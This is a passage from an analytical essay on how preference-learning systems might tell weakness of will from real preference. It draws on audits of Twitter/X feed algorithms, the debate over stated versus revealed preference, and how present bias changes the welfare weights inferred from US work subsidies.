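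Surveys could help a learner tell weakness of will from preference. In the model, once sessions are long enough, users' satisfaction falls with session length if moreishness p is greater than q, and rises if q is greater. A platform could check which is greater by asking a small sample of users how satisfied they were. It could also ask how long they had meant to stay. The user in the third row of the table, for example, meant to watch two items and watched five.

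All of this depends on treating the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues openly stipulate. Their model doesn't show that the impulsive side is wrong, just as the woman's two choices didn't show that she should have gone to bed.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best-known comparison of engagement with what users say they want is an audit of Twitter, now X, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, repost, linger and so on. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed.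 Users rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

In the 2023 preprint of their audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues report the differences between the two lists in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets normally vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
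|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so a learner that relied on engagement data would have done a little better than one that showed the latest posts. It would have done worse for political tweets, where anger also rose most. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

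This fits the idea that people react to things they would rather not see, but the audit can't show that the reaction is weakness of will. The participants were volunteers from an online work site, and were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users overall. They rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them, and the audit covered only a short period.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests which behaviours mislead an algorithm most. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then judged which values each post in their feeds expressed. A correlation of 1 between a user's values and those in their feed would mean that the values came in the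 same order in both.

Posts from the accounts users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. Among these, the posts the algorithm favoured had a correlation of −0.15, with −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. These correlations are weak, but the change of sign is notable because the algorithm was choosing from accounts the users had picked themselves.

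Following an account is a bit like refusing the late-night bargain a day ahead, since people decide what they want to see before any particular post provokes them. People also like and repost in the moment, but those actions matched their values about as well as their choice of accounts did, or better. Replies matched poorly, with a correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

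Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm treats the replies as a sign of interest, and it then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and they have little data on replies. Only 149 participants produced the engagements they analysed, and fewer than 7% of those engagements were replies.

Arguing with someone you disagree with isn't necessarily weak-willed, either. A woman who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be acting on her deepest values, and would do the same when well rested. The algorithm's mistake is to treat her reply as evidence that she wants to see more false claims. A designer who blamed all the misalignment on akrasia would correct for weakness of will where there was none. The easiest improvement for a learner may be to determine what each kind of behaviour is evidence of before combining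 them.

### Whether stated preference should be the standard

These studies judge behaviour against what people say, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those statements. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because people may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix began with users' ratings of films and found that data on what they watched served its business goals better. Using viewing data may have worked better because it exploited users' weakness of will, or because users had given five stars to worthy documentaries that they had no real wish to watch.

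Stated preferences have biases too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. Answering a survey is also behaviour, produced by its own planner, so the theorem applies to surveys as well as to clicks. A learner that treats people's statements as the truth is still making a normative assumption.

Milli and colleagues built a third list for each user from the tweets that user said they wanted. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Users may sincerely want such a feed, even on reflection, but it could still be bad for a country whose citizens need to hear from one another. As with the drivers on two roads,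 a learner can satisfy each person and still produce a result that few of them would choose for everyone.

The result may partly reflect the small pool of about 20 tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. The pool probably contained few polite tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list had much less hostility towards opponents and didn't increase users' exposure to their own side. But the researchers supplied the preference for less hostility.

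I think stated preference deserves considerable weight but should not be the final standard. The case for it is strongest where several kinds of evidence agree. If the woman refuses the late night in advance, regrets it the next day, and sets her phone to lock at eleven, it would be unreasonable to insist that she really wants to stay up. There is some sign of such agreement on platforms, where people decide more calmly whether to return than whether to watch the next video. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back.

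When the evidence conflicts, the learner has no neutral way to decide. It could try to infer what the woman would want if fully informed, but she already knows she will be tired. And if the economists who doubt that there is a rational agent inside each of us are right, there may be no fact about which of her choices expresses her real preference. A system can then avoid choosing for her by making it easy to commit in advance and letting her decide whether to.

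### How present bias affects the values inferred from taxes

Individual weakness of will can also distort what a learner infers about a government. In 2016, the economist Benjamin Lockwood examined how present bias changes the welfare weights inferred from US taxes. The effect is clearest in a subsidy for low-paid work.

Suppose a government already adds 30 cents to every dollar that poor workers earn, and decides to spend $100 more on raising the rate. Workers respond by earning another $50, which costs the government a further $15 in subsidy. If they are rational, the extra income barely makes up for the effort, so they gain about $100. The government has spent $115 to make workers about $100 better off, so a learner using the inverse optimal-tax method infers that the government values a dollar for poor workers at $1.15.

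Suppose instead that the effort comes before the pay, and workers count the later pay at only 80% of its value. They stop working when another dollar of earnings, worth $1.30 with the subsidy, takes effort that costs them $1.04. By their own calmer judgement they are working too little, and each extra dollar they earn leaves them 26 cents better off. Earning the extra $50 therefore leaves them $13 better off, and the government has paid $115 to provide $113 of benefit. The implied weight falls to about 1.02.

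A learner can thus infer from the same policy either a marked preference for poor workers or almost none, depending on how it models the workers' psychology. The second figure also assumes that officials knew about present bias and counted the $13 as a benefit. If they thought workers were rational, they were willing to pay $115 for what they believed was a $100 gain, and 1.15 is the better estimate of what they valued.
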